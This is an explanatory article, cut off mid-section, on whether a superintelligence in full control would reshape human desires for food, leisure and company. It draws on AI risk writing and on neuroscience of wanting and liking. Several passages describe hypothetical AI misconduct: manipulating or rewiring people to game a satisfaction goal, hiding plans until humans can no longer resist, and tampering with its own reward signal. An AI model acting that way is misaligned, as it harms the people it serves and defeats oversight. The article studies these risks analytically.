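# Would a superintelligence in full control reshape what humans want and enjoy?

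## The claim and the assumptions it rests on

Since the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen to people if machines far more capable than any human took control and nobody could take it back. The best-known worry is that everybody would die. Another possibility is that people would live on but want and enjoy different things, because the machines had changed them.

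In an invented example, a woman lives three generations after such a machine took over. She eats the same grey porridge three times a day and finds it delicious, but the smell of frying onions, which her great-grandparents loved, doesn't appeal to her. In the evenings she watches coloured lights drift across a wall for hours, completely absorbed. The machine chose her four companions, and she never misses anyone else. If a visitor offered her an old-fashioned life with restaurants, football and quarrelsome cousins, she would turn it down because she prefers her own.

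In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) describes a milder arrangement he calls a "Dog AI Life", in which a system orders the groceries, catches health risks before symptoms appear, provides mental stimulation and maintains a person's sense of belonging. People who live this way may still want roughly what people want now, but get it without effort. The claim is about a change in the wants themselves, as with the woman with the porridge.

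The claim is that an AI system with overwhelming and irreversible control *would* change human desires, and with them food, leisure and social life, toward ends that the system prefers. This is much stronger than the claim that such a system *could* do so, which follows almost directly from assuming that it is powerful enough.

### What the words mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Optimisation means searching among possible actions for the one that scores best on some measure. For example, a navigation app searches among possible routes for the one with the shortest travel time.

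In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats intelligence as roughly this skill, the search for the best means to an end. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent system might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, and leaves open how likely each one is and how hard it would be to build. So knowing that a system is superintelligent isn't enough to know what it would want from people, or whether it would want anything from them.

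A superintelligence has supreme control if no person, institution or rival system can resist, punish or reverse what it does. This is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy alone, but it is somewhat stricter. Bostrom allows that a singleton might be unsure of its own stability, and might avoid inventing things that would help rebels if it ever collapsed. A system that has to plan for rebels does not yet have supreme control.

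The remaining terms concern people, and the example of a smoker shows why several are needed. She craves a cigarette, but she no longer enjoys smoking, and it harms her. Her craving is a desire, a disposition to seek something. Enjoyment is the pleasure she gets from something, which may be absent even when she seeks it. Welfare is what is good for her, whatever she seeks or enjoys, and smoking reduces it by damaging her lungs. All this rests on what one can call the human reward structure, which consists of the brain processes that make things pleasant or sought after and the things that trigger those processes, in this case nicotine.

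Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in an interview with Discover magazine that pleasure is machinery for turning off parts of the brain. In his account, the machinery has a bug: anybody who gains control of it will keep using it, which is how addiction arises. He presented this as one theory among others. Of this theory, the argument about superintelligence requires only that pleasure has a mechanism and that somebody other than the person who feels it might learn to control it.

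Reshaping means changing what living people or their descendants want or enjoy, whether by persuasion, environment, drugs, surgery or breeding. A powerful system could reshape the smoker by erasing her craving or by making cigarettes pleasant for her again. If it invented a harmless cigarette instead, that wouldn't be reshaping, because it would change the world and leave her desires as they were. Calling a change reshaping doesn't imply that it is good or bad. Erasing the craving, for example, would probably do her good, and she might well have asked for it.

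### Five premises

The argument for the claim runs as follows.

1. The system has supreme control.
2. It acts on preferences about how the world is.
3. Human desires are open to change, and the system has the means to change them.
4. The state of humans that it most prefers differs from the present one.
5. Nothing in its preferences protects people's desires as they are.

Therefore the system changes human desires toward the state that it prefers.

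The premise about control is a claim about technology, and partly about politics, because governments and rival systems would have to fail to stop the superintelligence. The premise that desires are open to change is a claim about both humans and technology, because human wants have to be changeable and there have to be tools that can change them. The other three premises concern the system's goals. Biologists and psychologists can study how far human wants change, and engineers can study what present AI systems do to their users, but nobody can inspect the goals of a superintelligence that hasn't been built.

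Here, a system "prefers" one state of the world to another if it reliably acts to bring about the first rather than the second, whether or not it feels anything. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines. He points out that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it came from a social species, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. The premises don't imply that a machine would reshape people out of vanity or enjoyment of ruling, as a human tyrant might.

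The premises also leave a gap. One of them says that the system's preferred state of humans differs from the present one, which would be true of a system that preferred a world with no humans. All five premises would then hold, and the outcome would be a massacre rather than reshaping. Reshaping requires a narrower premise, that the state the system most prefers contains living people (or their descendants) who want or enjoy different things from people now. This is a much stronger assumption about the system's goals, and it is easy to make without noticing. The change must also be worth the effort to the system. If it had only a faint preference for docile humans and a better use for its time, it might never change them.

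The animals in Jones's lecture help show what happens when a premise fails. A cat can leave through the cat flap and hunt all night, so its owner lacks supreme control. A caged bird is safe and well fed, and its owner controls nearly everything about its life, but the cage leaves it no room to use its abilities. The owner has changed the bird's surroundings but not its drive to fly, so control alone can cause a lot of frustration without changing any desires.

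The last premise, that nothing protects people's present desires, could be false even if the system is not kind. Bostrom lists several reasons why a singleton might decline to develop a technology: it foresees no use for it, it would take too many resources, one of its final goals requires it to abstain, or it has bound itself by an earlier commitment that still holds when keeping it has become inconvenient. Any of these could apply to tools for changing human wants. A commitment could protect people even if the system had no affection for them. Bostrom notes that a system might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others can trust it. If it promised to leave people's minds alone while it still needed human cooperation, the promise might still bind it after that need had passed. The premise could also hold for a kind system, which might care a great deal about whether people get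 what they want but have no view about which things they want.

### Three other outcomes

People most often confuse reshaping with extinction, since both end with today's humans gone in some sense. Bostrom's argument for taking extinction seriously does not assume a hostile machine. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and their bodies and cities are physical resources. If the system expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, he writes, it would immediately act against people. This reasoning does not apply to reshaping because it involves no preference about how humans live.

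In the case of benign neglect, the system leaves people as they are because it has no use for them and they are not in its way. Bostrom's points about resources weigh against this outcome too. Once a system can build self-copying space probes, taking more matter and energy requires so little effort that even a marginal gain would justify it. Even a system that cared about only one small region would have reason to collect resources from outside it, for defence or computing. The system would therefore need some reason to spare people who occupy matter it could use. In an intermediate case, the system changes people's tastes without steering toward the new ones. For example, if it covered most of the farmland with machinery, people might learn to like what still grew. The claim is about steering, so this side effect would not support it.

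The third outcome is that the AI tampers with its own reward signal. Developers train many AI systems with a numerical score that goes up when the system does what they intended. A capable system might gain control of the mechanism that issues the score and set it permanently to the maximum, much as Minsky's addict takes hold of his own pleasure centre. Such a system changes itself, or its own inputs, and has no further interest in what humans eat or whom they meet. It might still kill people to guard the signal. The premise that the system acts on preferences about how the world is rules this case out, and Bostrom gives a reason why a system with such preferences would not drift into it: a goal is more likely to come about if the system goes on having that goal, so the system has reason to prevent changes to it. (The boundary blurs if the score consists of human approval. A system could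 then push its score up by making people easier to please, and tampering with the signal would amount to reshaping the people who produce it.)

### What different goals predict

Which of these outcomes to expect depends on what the system's goals say about people, and it helps to divide the possibilities into three.

A system with a satisfaction goal scores the world by how fully people's desires are met or by how pleased people are. It needs living people, or at least living minds, to have anything to score. It can raise the score by giving people what they want or by altering them until they want what is easy to give, and the prediction is that it will reshape them whenever the second method is easier. Bostrom later gives examples of this type, in which machines make people happy by interfering directly with their brains.

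Partial care means the system has preferences about humans other than wanting them to live as they choose. A dog breeder who loves a certain shape of muzzle cares about dogs in this way. The prediction is again that people survive and change, but they may not be content. A system that liked human music might keep composers, and if anxious composers wrote the music it preferred, it would keep them anxious.

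An indifferent system has no preferences about people, so the prediction is extinction or neglect, depending on whether people are in the way. It could still reshape people if doing so helped with some other goal. A system that needed human workers, for example, might well make them docile. But that reason lasts only as long as the need, and a system with supreme control and good machinery has little need of human workers. Bostrom makes a parallel point about good treatment. One might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare is the pi-calculator's best way to get its digits, but the good treatment would end when the situation changed.

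So anyone who believes a superintelligence would reshape what humans want and enjoy must make the fairly specific assumption that its goals concern people, but in the wrong way.

### Where the idea comes from

Novelists explored the idea of reshaping what people want before computer scientists did. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles to fit their station in life, trains them from infancy to like it, and hands out a pleasure drug called soma. The rulers are human, but writers on AI later discussed most of the same methods.

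In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science-Fiction, 1947), small black robots run by one great brain on a distant planet arrive in a quiet town and explain that they exist "only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind". They take over police work, announce that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and put the hero out of business while assuring him that he need not work any more. As Kirkus Reviews summarised it, they forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". For most of the story the robots confine people, who still want to drive and run their shops. They begin to reshape people when they operate on those who resist. Their inventor comes back from surgery with no memory of his former life and declares that he is happy. All five premises hold in the story, and the robots' goal is a mixture of safety and satisfaction.

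Minsky came close to the claim in a 1966 article for Scientific American. He wrote that once programs could genuinely improve themselves, rapid evolution would begin, and that "the nature of our activities and aspirations would be changed utterly" whether or not people kept some control. The mere presence of superior minds might be enough to cause this change, and Minsky did not say that the machines would set out to change anybody's aspirations.

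A better-known remark came four years later. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature for Life magazine, Darrach (1970) discussed computers that might one day run the economy or the nuclear defences. He quoted Minsky as saying that people would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the same article, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon worried that automation could dissolve the work ethic too fast and leave masses of people to "the diseases of leisure".

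Minsky may not have made the remark about pets. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects complaints about Darrach's article, which misspelt the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him, but the denial that Muehlhauser details concerns a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years. Even if Minsky did make the remark about pets, it is about who holds power, and an owner can keep a pet without changing what the animal wants. The 1966 sentence, which is certainly Minsky's, is closer to the claim.

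The idea returned in 2025, when one ending of the scenario *AI 2027* featured engineered human-like creatures and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mentioned edited humans in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction rather than reshaping, however. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online companion to the book's fifth chapter, they argue that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. If they are right about the second point, an AI is unlikely to have either a satisfaction goal or partial care for people, the two main routes to reshaping.

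## How far human desires for food, leisure and company can be changed

Human desires are open to change. Tastes shift with age, company and illness, and neuroscientists have deliberately shifted some, mostly in rats. It is less clear how far anyone can choose the direction of the change. A system that steers people toward a state it prefers would need that control, because disturbing what people want, as a fever can, isn't enough.

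### How a brain learns what to seek

The evidence ties dopamine more closely to learning and motivation than to pleasure, though magazine articles often call it the brain's pleasure chemical.

The best-known evidence on learning comes from recordings in macaques that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired faster when a reward, or a cue that announced one, came unexpectedly. The neurons didn't react to a reward that the animal fully expected, and they slowed down when an expected reward failed to arrive. So the firing tracked the gap between what the monkey expected and what it got, which researchers call the reward prediction error. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had already put this quantity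 at the centre of a learning method for machines in the 1980s. Its usual form is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward the learner has just received, V(now) is the value it had assigned to the situation it was in, V(next) is the value of the situation it has moved into, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After every step the learner adjusts V(now) a little in the direction of δ. Suppose a bell always rings just before a squirt of juice worth 1, and nothing follows the juice. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After many rounds the bell itself has a value of about 1, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and the surprise comes at the bell instead. The monkey now cares about the bell.

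The recordings show only that the firing accompanies surprise. To test whether dopamine causes the learning, Steinberg and colleagues used an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no longer surprising. The researchers made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to laser light (a technique called optogenetics) and used a laser to switch them on. These rats did learn about the added cue. An outsider who controls the dopamine signal can therefore make an animal attach importance to something it would otherwise ignore.

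Neuroscientists disagree about whether the dopamine signal concerns only reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. If they are right, altering this system to change what people seek might also change what they believe about the world, making it a less precise way to change desires.

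### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that made them doubt that dopamine produces pleasure. Rats can't say how much they enjoy food, but like human infants they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces give some measure of enjoyment. Experimenters removed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine from two reward regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar solution ran into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

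Robinson and Berridge separate "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The separation seems to hold in people as well as rats. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one. Wanting in this sense is only part of desire. A person can also calmly desire something, such as a pension, because she has thought about it. Experiments on rats reveal little about desires of that kind.

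The distinction between wanting and liking explains why a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues, sometimes for years, so wanting grows while liking stays level or falls. In one ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, although they liked it about as much as before. People may not notice what they want. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they kept pressing the one for cocaine. So asking people what they want might not reveal that somebody had changed their desires.

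Brain stimulation can even make an animal want something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used lasers to stimulate part of the amygdala, a region that helps give things their emotional importance. Rats stimulated when they got sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats stimulated when they got cocaine did the reverse. By the fourth day, both groups chose the paired reward 87 percent of the time, while control rats split their choices about evenly. The team then switched on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave painful shocks. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, and many kicked bedding over it. Stimulated rats took five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time,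 so the shocks apparently still hurt, but they climbed over a barrier to get back to the rod.

This experiment's result has two important limits. The same stimulation did not draw rats to a wooden block, or to a nearly identical rod without current. It seems to have amplified, and in the case of the shocks reversed, the importance an object already had, but it did not create a desire for an object of no interest. The attraction also depended on the laser. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with two groups of stimulated rats, which took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the controls. On the day the laser stayed off, one group fell to about 22 percent of its earlier level and the other to below 15 percent. Both returned to the rod when the laser came on again.

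According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting and liking normally go together, and the cases in which they separate often involve artificial interference or illness. This is a good reason to doubt that hidden addictions are common in ordinary life. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be a source of artificial interference.

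### When a signal outlives its use

Wanting and liking respond to cues that usually accompanied what kept human ancestors alive, rather than directly to those things. The tongue detects sugar, not energy, but in the wild sweet things usually contained energy. Ancestors who enjoyed sweetness therefore ate better than those who didn't, without having to care about calories. People also enjoy saccharin and similar sweeteners, which taste sweet but supply little or no energy. Learning can correct some of these mismatches. The dopamine-depleted rats, for example, came to gape at a sweet taste after the experimenters trained them to associate it with sickness.

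The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen studied a more dramatic kind of mismatch, the supernormal stimulus, which is an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that produces a stronger response than the real thing. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* summarises the classic experiments, in which herring gull chicks responded more to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg". The same paper reports that young rockfish attack the glowing lures of a small jellyfish, probably for a similar reason. The jellyfish doesn't know what rockfish want, so exploiting a desire doesn't take much intelligence if natural selection has enough time to produce the lure. Chocolate makers do it faster, and *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as a human example because its producers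 have tuned the sugar and fat for the greatest effect.

Exaggerating a natural signal doesn't always strengthen an animal's response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* predicted that the begging calls of cuckoo chicks would make barn swallows bring more food. When the calls were played at swallow nests, the parents brought no more food, and the males brought less. Finding the features an animal does respond to usually takes many trials, and a superintelligence would be good at that kind of search.

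### Food

In 2019, Hall and colleagues published the most careful experiment on how a food supply changes eating. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* and *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, which both reanalyse its data, describe the design. Ten men and ten women with stable weight lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on a diet of ultra-processed food, roughly the packaged industrial kind, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. They ate alone and received about twice the energy they needed, so they could eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

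On the ultra-processed diet people ate 508 kilocalories more per day, according to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, almost all of it carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kilograms in those two weeks and lost 0.9 on the other diet. But they rated the two diets as equally pleasant. The obvious explanation, that factory food is irresistibly delicious, therefore doesn't fit, and *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* looks instead to how much energy the food packs into each bite and how fast people can eat it. (The researchers had matched energy density with drinks included, so the solid food could still differ.)

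The trial shows a large change in behaviour, but it isn't clear that anyone's desires changed. The participants may have had the same appetite throughout and eaten food that satisfied it more slowly. If so, the trial changed their food but not their appetite, like the owner who changes a bird's cage but not its drive to fly. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether a lasting taste develops.

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a later trial in which 55 adults in England ate each diet for eight weeks, with both diets following official nutrition advice. Before the trial, the participants already got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. They lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and still lost 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. Processing mattered, but much less than the first trial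 might suggest, and better recipes seem to have offset part of its effect. None of the controlled feeding trials covered in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* was much larger or any longer than this one.

Drugs act on appetite more directly. Semaglutide and its relatives imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces hunger, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients unexpectedly reported also losing interest in drinking, and researchers then gave the drugs to people with alcohol use disorder. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that low doses of semaglutide reduced weekly craving for alcohol, the amount people drank in the laboratory and the number of drinks per drinking day. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* points out that they didn't drink on fewer days. In a trial, exenatide, an older drug of the same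 type, reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues but did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days compared with placebo.

Semaglutide, a weekly injection that makes people want less food and alcohol, is about as close as medicine has come to adjusting desire in general. How it does this isn't settled. In the trial behind *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, participants on the drug also lost 5 percent of their body weight, while those on placebo stayed about the same. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether people drink less because the drugs act on reward in the brain, because they lose weight or because the treatment makes them feel unwell. If someone avoids wine because it now makes her queasy, her desire has changed only in a crude sense. The drugs also only reduce desires, and there is no sign so far that they can create new ones.

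### Leisure

A slot machine's lights and sounds might mean money but usually don't, and this uncertainty seems to strengthen their pull. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge review, a cue followed by a reward half the time attracted rats more than a cue always followed by one. One possible reason is that uncertain rewards keep producing prediction errors, which are differences between the reward received and the reward expected. If a machine pays 1 on half of all spins, a player learns to expect about 0.5, so every win produces an error of about 0.5. If every spin paid 1, the error would fade to zero as the player learned to expect it. A designer can therefore keep surprising players for as long as they stay, and many video games with random prizes work the same way.

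Losses produce errors of −0.5 just as often, though, so the formula alone can't explain why people keep playing. The difference between wanting and liking may help explain it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* connects wanting with anticipating a win and liking with the outcome. A player could strongly want to play before each spin and get little pleasure after it. Gambling cues set off unusually strong responses in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers, but most people who try a slot machine don't become compulsive.

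Some of the best evidence that a chemical can change how people spend their time comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to develop a behavioural addiction. But some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop, binge on food or watch pornography. These patients had sought treatment for a tremor or stiffness, not new pastimes, and their doctors couldn't choose which urges they would develop. The drug strengthened wanting in general, and the patient's history and surroundings presumably determined what they wanted.

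### Company

The desire for other people behaves a little like hunger. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes an experiment in which people who spent a short period alone had midbrain responses resembling those of people who had fasted. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports another experiment, in which isolated people wanted contact more with every hour alone. Going without food had almost twice as strong an effect on the desire for food. Mice also seek more company after a short isolation, and then less as they get it. Researchers can also raise the desire directly in mice. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* reports that switching on a small group of dopamine neurons increased the animals' preference for company.

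*Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that animals isolated for less than a week become more sociable, while those isolated for over two weeks develop harmful effects that then worsen. In the human experiment, people who scored high on chronic loneliness showed a weaker craving response to being alone. They may have come to want company less because they had gone without it for so long, or they may have differed from the start.

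Prolonged loneliness is the closest known parallel to the woman who has four companions and never misses anyone else, but it seems to dull the desire for people by damaging the lonely person. It is a poor match because the woman is perfectly sociable with the four companions the machine picked for her and has no interest in a fifth. No experiment comes close to producing that combination.

Company also affects other desires. The isolated mice in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* ate more, and those that ate most also sought the most company afterwards. People isolated in the experiment on contact and hunger reported no increase in hunger, so mice may be a bad guide here. However, *Social Isolation, Brain Food Cue Processing, Eating Behaviors, and Mental Health Symptoms* reports that loneliness in 93 women was associated with altered brain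 responses to food, especially sweet food. The study assessed each woman at only one point in time, so it can't establish which caused which. If desires for food, drink and company share mechanisms, as the alcohol results also hint, changing one without affecting the others would be difficult.

### Electrodes

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current through certain parts of their own brains. This suggested that they had found a pleasure centre, the machinery that Minsky's addict gains access to, but the research on wanting and liking has made the lever-pressing harder to interpret, because an animal might work for a current without enjoying it. The behaviour also isn't universal. In Nguyen and Berridge's experiment, only about 60 percent of the stimulated rats would work for the laser alone, though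 the rest were still strongly drawn to the shock rod.

In deep brain stimulation, a device under the skin sends regular pulses through implanted electrodes to a chosen spot in the brain. Surgeons mostly use it to treat illnesses that resist other therapy. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and his obsessions eased within weeks. Music had never meant much to him. He liked the Rolling Stones best, and his taste hadn't changed in decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else,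 without getting tired of it. When the device's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

Mr. B. is only one patient, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that his new confidence might explain his new taste, since he felt like the hero of a film when he listened. But the switching back makes coincidence unlikely, and in his case liking seems to have changed along with wanting. The surgeons were treating his anxiety, not trying to make him like Johnny Cash, and he might have come to like other music if a different song had been on the radio.

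Other cases are less clear. *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012) reports that a 38-year-old man with severe alcohol addiction chose more cautiously in a gambling task with his stimulator on than with it off. The *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* report that a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder gave up smoking and lost a good deal of weight after the same kind of operation, but that it was unclear whether the stimulation had caused either change.

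### How close known methods come to a chosen desire

For the claim to come true, the system would have to give people lasting desires of its own choosing that were at least as complicated as a taste in music or friends. Researchers and doctors have managed parts of this separately. Warlow and colleagues decided in advance whether a rat would become fixated on sugar or on cocaine, but those are simple things to want, and rats that crave a shock rod mostly lose the craving when the laser is switched off. Mr. B.'s taste was complicated and lasted for years, but only while the current was on, and nobody had chosen it for him. Addictive drugs can leave a desire that persists long after the last dose, but they do so unreliably. Of the people who try heroin, 25 to 40 percent become addicted, and among patients who receive opioids for pain, under 4 percent develop a problem.

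Nobody appears to have chosen a complex desire, instilled it in a healthy adult, and had it last after the intervention stopped. Upbringing comes closest. Parents and schools give healthy children lasting tastes for a cuisine, a sport or a religion, but this is slow and the results often disappoint the parents. Breeders have changed how animals tend to behave, over generations. These methods are relevant because the claim covers descendants as well as living people, and a system with supreme control could take as long as the methods require.

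Human desires can be changed, and it is a fairly reasonable extrapolation that a superintelligence could change them as it liked. Electrodes and pills are crude early tools that act on large groups of cells at once, and more precise ones are probably possible. Changing one desire without affecting others may be harder, because the spillover could reflect how brains are built. Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash arrived together with a new idea of who he was, so perhaps a complex desire can't change alone. Even then, spillover would stop a superintelligence only if it cared about the parts of a person it had not meant to change.

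How precisely a superintelligence would have to change human desires depends on its goal. If it only wanted people to be pleased, no matter by what, fairly blunt methods might be enough. The woman with the porridge would require far more precision, because her tastes in food, leisure and company would all have to change in particular directions, and she would have to prefer the result. Her desires would also have to stay in balance for her whole life, and preferably her children's would too.

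## When the goal is to satisfy people: changing the wants instead of the world

Someone who wants a car she can't afford can earn more money or talk herself out of wanting the car. Both close the gap between what she wants and what she has. A system whose goal is to satisfy people can likewise change what they have or change what they want. Unless its goal rules out one of these, the system has reason to pick whichever gives more satisfaction for the effort.

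### Taking the goal literally

Bostrom calls what can then go wrong "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as an AI doing what people ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way because that turns out to be easiest. For example, an AI asked to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles instead of giving them a reason to smile. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, recounts Bostrom's point that if the programmers forbade the AI to touch the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A request for happiness leads to electrodes that constantly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres.

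Some of these cases, such as the paralysed smile, leave what a person wants and enjoys unchanged, so they aren't reshaping. The electrodes do change what a person enjoys, though crudely, because her pleasure no longer depends on food or friends. An older example in the writing on AI risk is closer to the woman with the porridge. In it, a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build and maintain a utopia for their current, complicated tastes.

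Bostrom argues that knowing nobody wanted the jars wouldn't stop a superintelligence, because it acts on the goal it has, whatever its makers had in mind. This assumes that the AI's goal is its makers' words, read literally. Developers now mostly train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and nobody knows what goal such training would produce in a superintelligence. But if the goal were anything like "get high ratings", the same problem would arise, because the AI could also raise its ratings by changing the raters.

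In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim at people's preferences rather than their happiness. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary by a reader new to the field, he uses "preference" as economists do, for whatever a person would choose from a set of options. This helps with the electrodes, since most people would turn them down. But preferences can change too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, credit Russell, among others, with the argument that a system built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. (Russell has applied this argument to social media.)

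### Dinner or paste

Suppose a dinner with friends is worth 10 to a woman, in arbitrary units, and providing it takes the system resources and effort worth 8 in the same units, including the food, the cooking and getting her busy friends together. A tub of nutritious paste, eaten alone, is worth 1 to her and takes 1 to provide. Dinner scores 10 − 8 = 2 a day and paste scores 1 − 1 = 0, so a system that can't change what she wants will serve dinner.

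Now suppose the system can make a one-off change to her, at a cost of M, after which paste is worth 10 to her. Paste then scores 10 − 1 = 9 a day. Over n days, the totals are

serving dinner: 2n

changing her: 9n − M

Changing her is the better option when 9n − M is greater than 2n, or when M is less than 7n. Over a week, M must be below 49, about the cost of six dinners, and few brain operations are that cheap. Over fifty years, the limit rises to 127,750, or nearly 16,000 dinners, so even a very expensive procedure would be worth it.

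The system doesn't need to be hostile to the woman to reach this result. She gets 10 a day whether she eats dinner or has learned to love paste, so the whole advantage of changing her tastes is the 7 a day the system saves by providing paste, which it could use to please somebody else. If the change could make paste worth 20 to her, the system would have a reason to change her tastes even if dinners took no more resources to provide than paste.

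Judged by the woman's original desires, however, paste is still worth 1 and costs 1, so fifty years of it add up to zero. Changing her desires costs M, so the total is −M, which is worse than doing nothing and much worse than the 2n from dinner. The same act is therefore the best or worst option depending on whether the system scores it by her new desires or her old ones, and a goal like "satisfy people" doesn't specify which.

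So far nobody has tried to stop the system. People who found out about the paste plan might switch the system off, or at least take away some of its resources. Let p be the probability that they do and L the loss if they do. Changing her then yields

9n − M − pL

and wins only if M + pL is less than 7n. Take a period of one year, so that 7n is 2,555, and let M be 500 and L be 10,000. With a 30 percent chance of effective resistance, M + pL comes to 3,500, and the system serves dinner. Under supreme control, p is zero. Only the 500 remains, and the system makes her love paste. It has had the same goal throughout.

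Bostrom describes a similar case in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do so only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Eventually it becomes smart enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It implants them if it can already overpower everyone, and otherwise it may hide the idea until it can. Years of good service would therefore be poor evidence that a system intended to keep pleasing people in the same way.

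The penalty for resistance covers only opposition from outside the system. If the system's goals ruled out altering people, or if it had made a binding promise not to, that restraint would work like an enormous M that supreme control wouldn't reduce. The calculation shows that a goal of satisfying people does not by itself include such a restraint, and that a system with only that goal could look restrained as long as people could fight back.

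### Which desires the system would choose

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks what a system of this kind would steer people toward. He assumes that drugs, brain surgery and extreme propaganda can give a person almost any set of values. He writes a careless version of "satisfy human preferences" as a sum over every possible goal u, in which the system gets credit for maximising u if the human agrees to it. Such a system would have an incentive to get the human to agree to whichever goal is easiest for it to score highly on.

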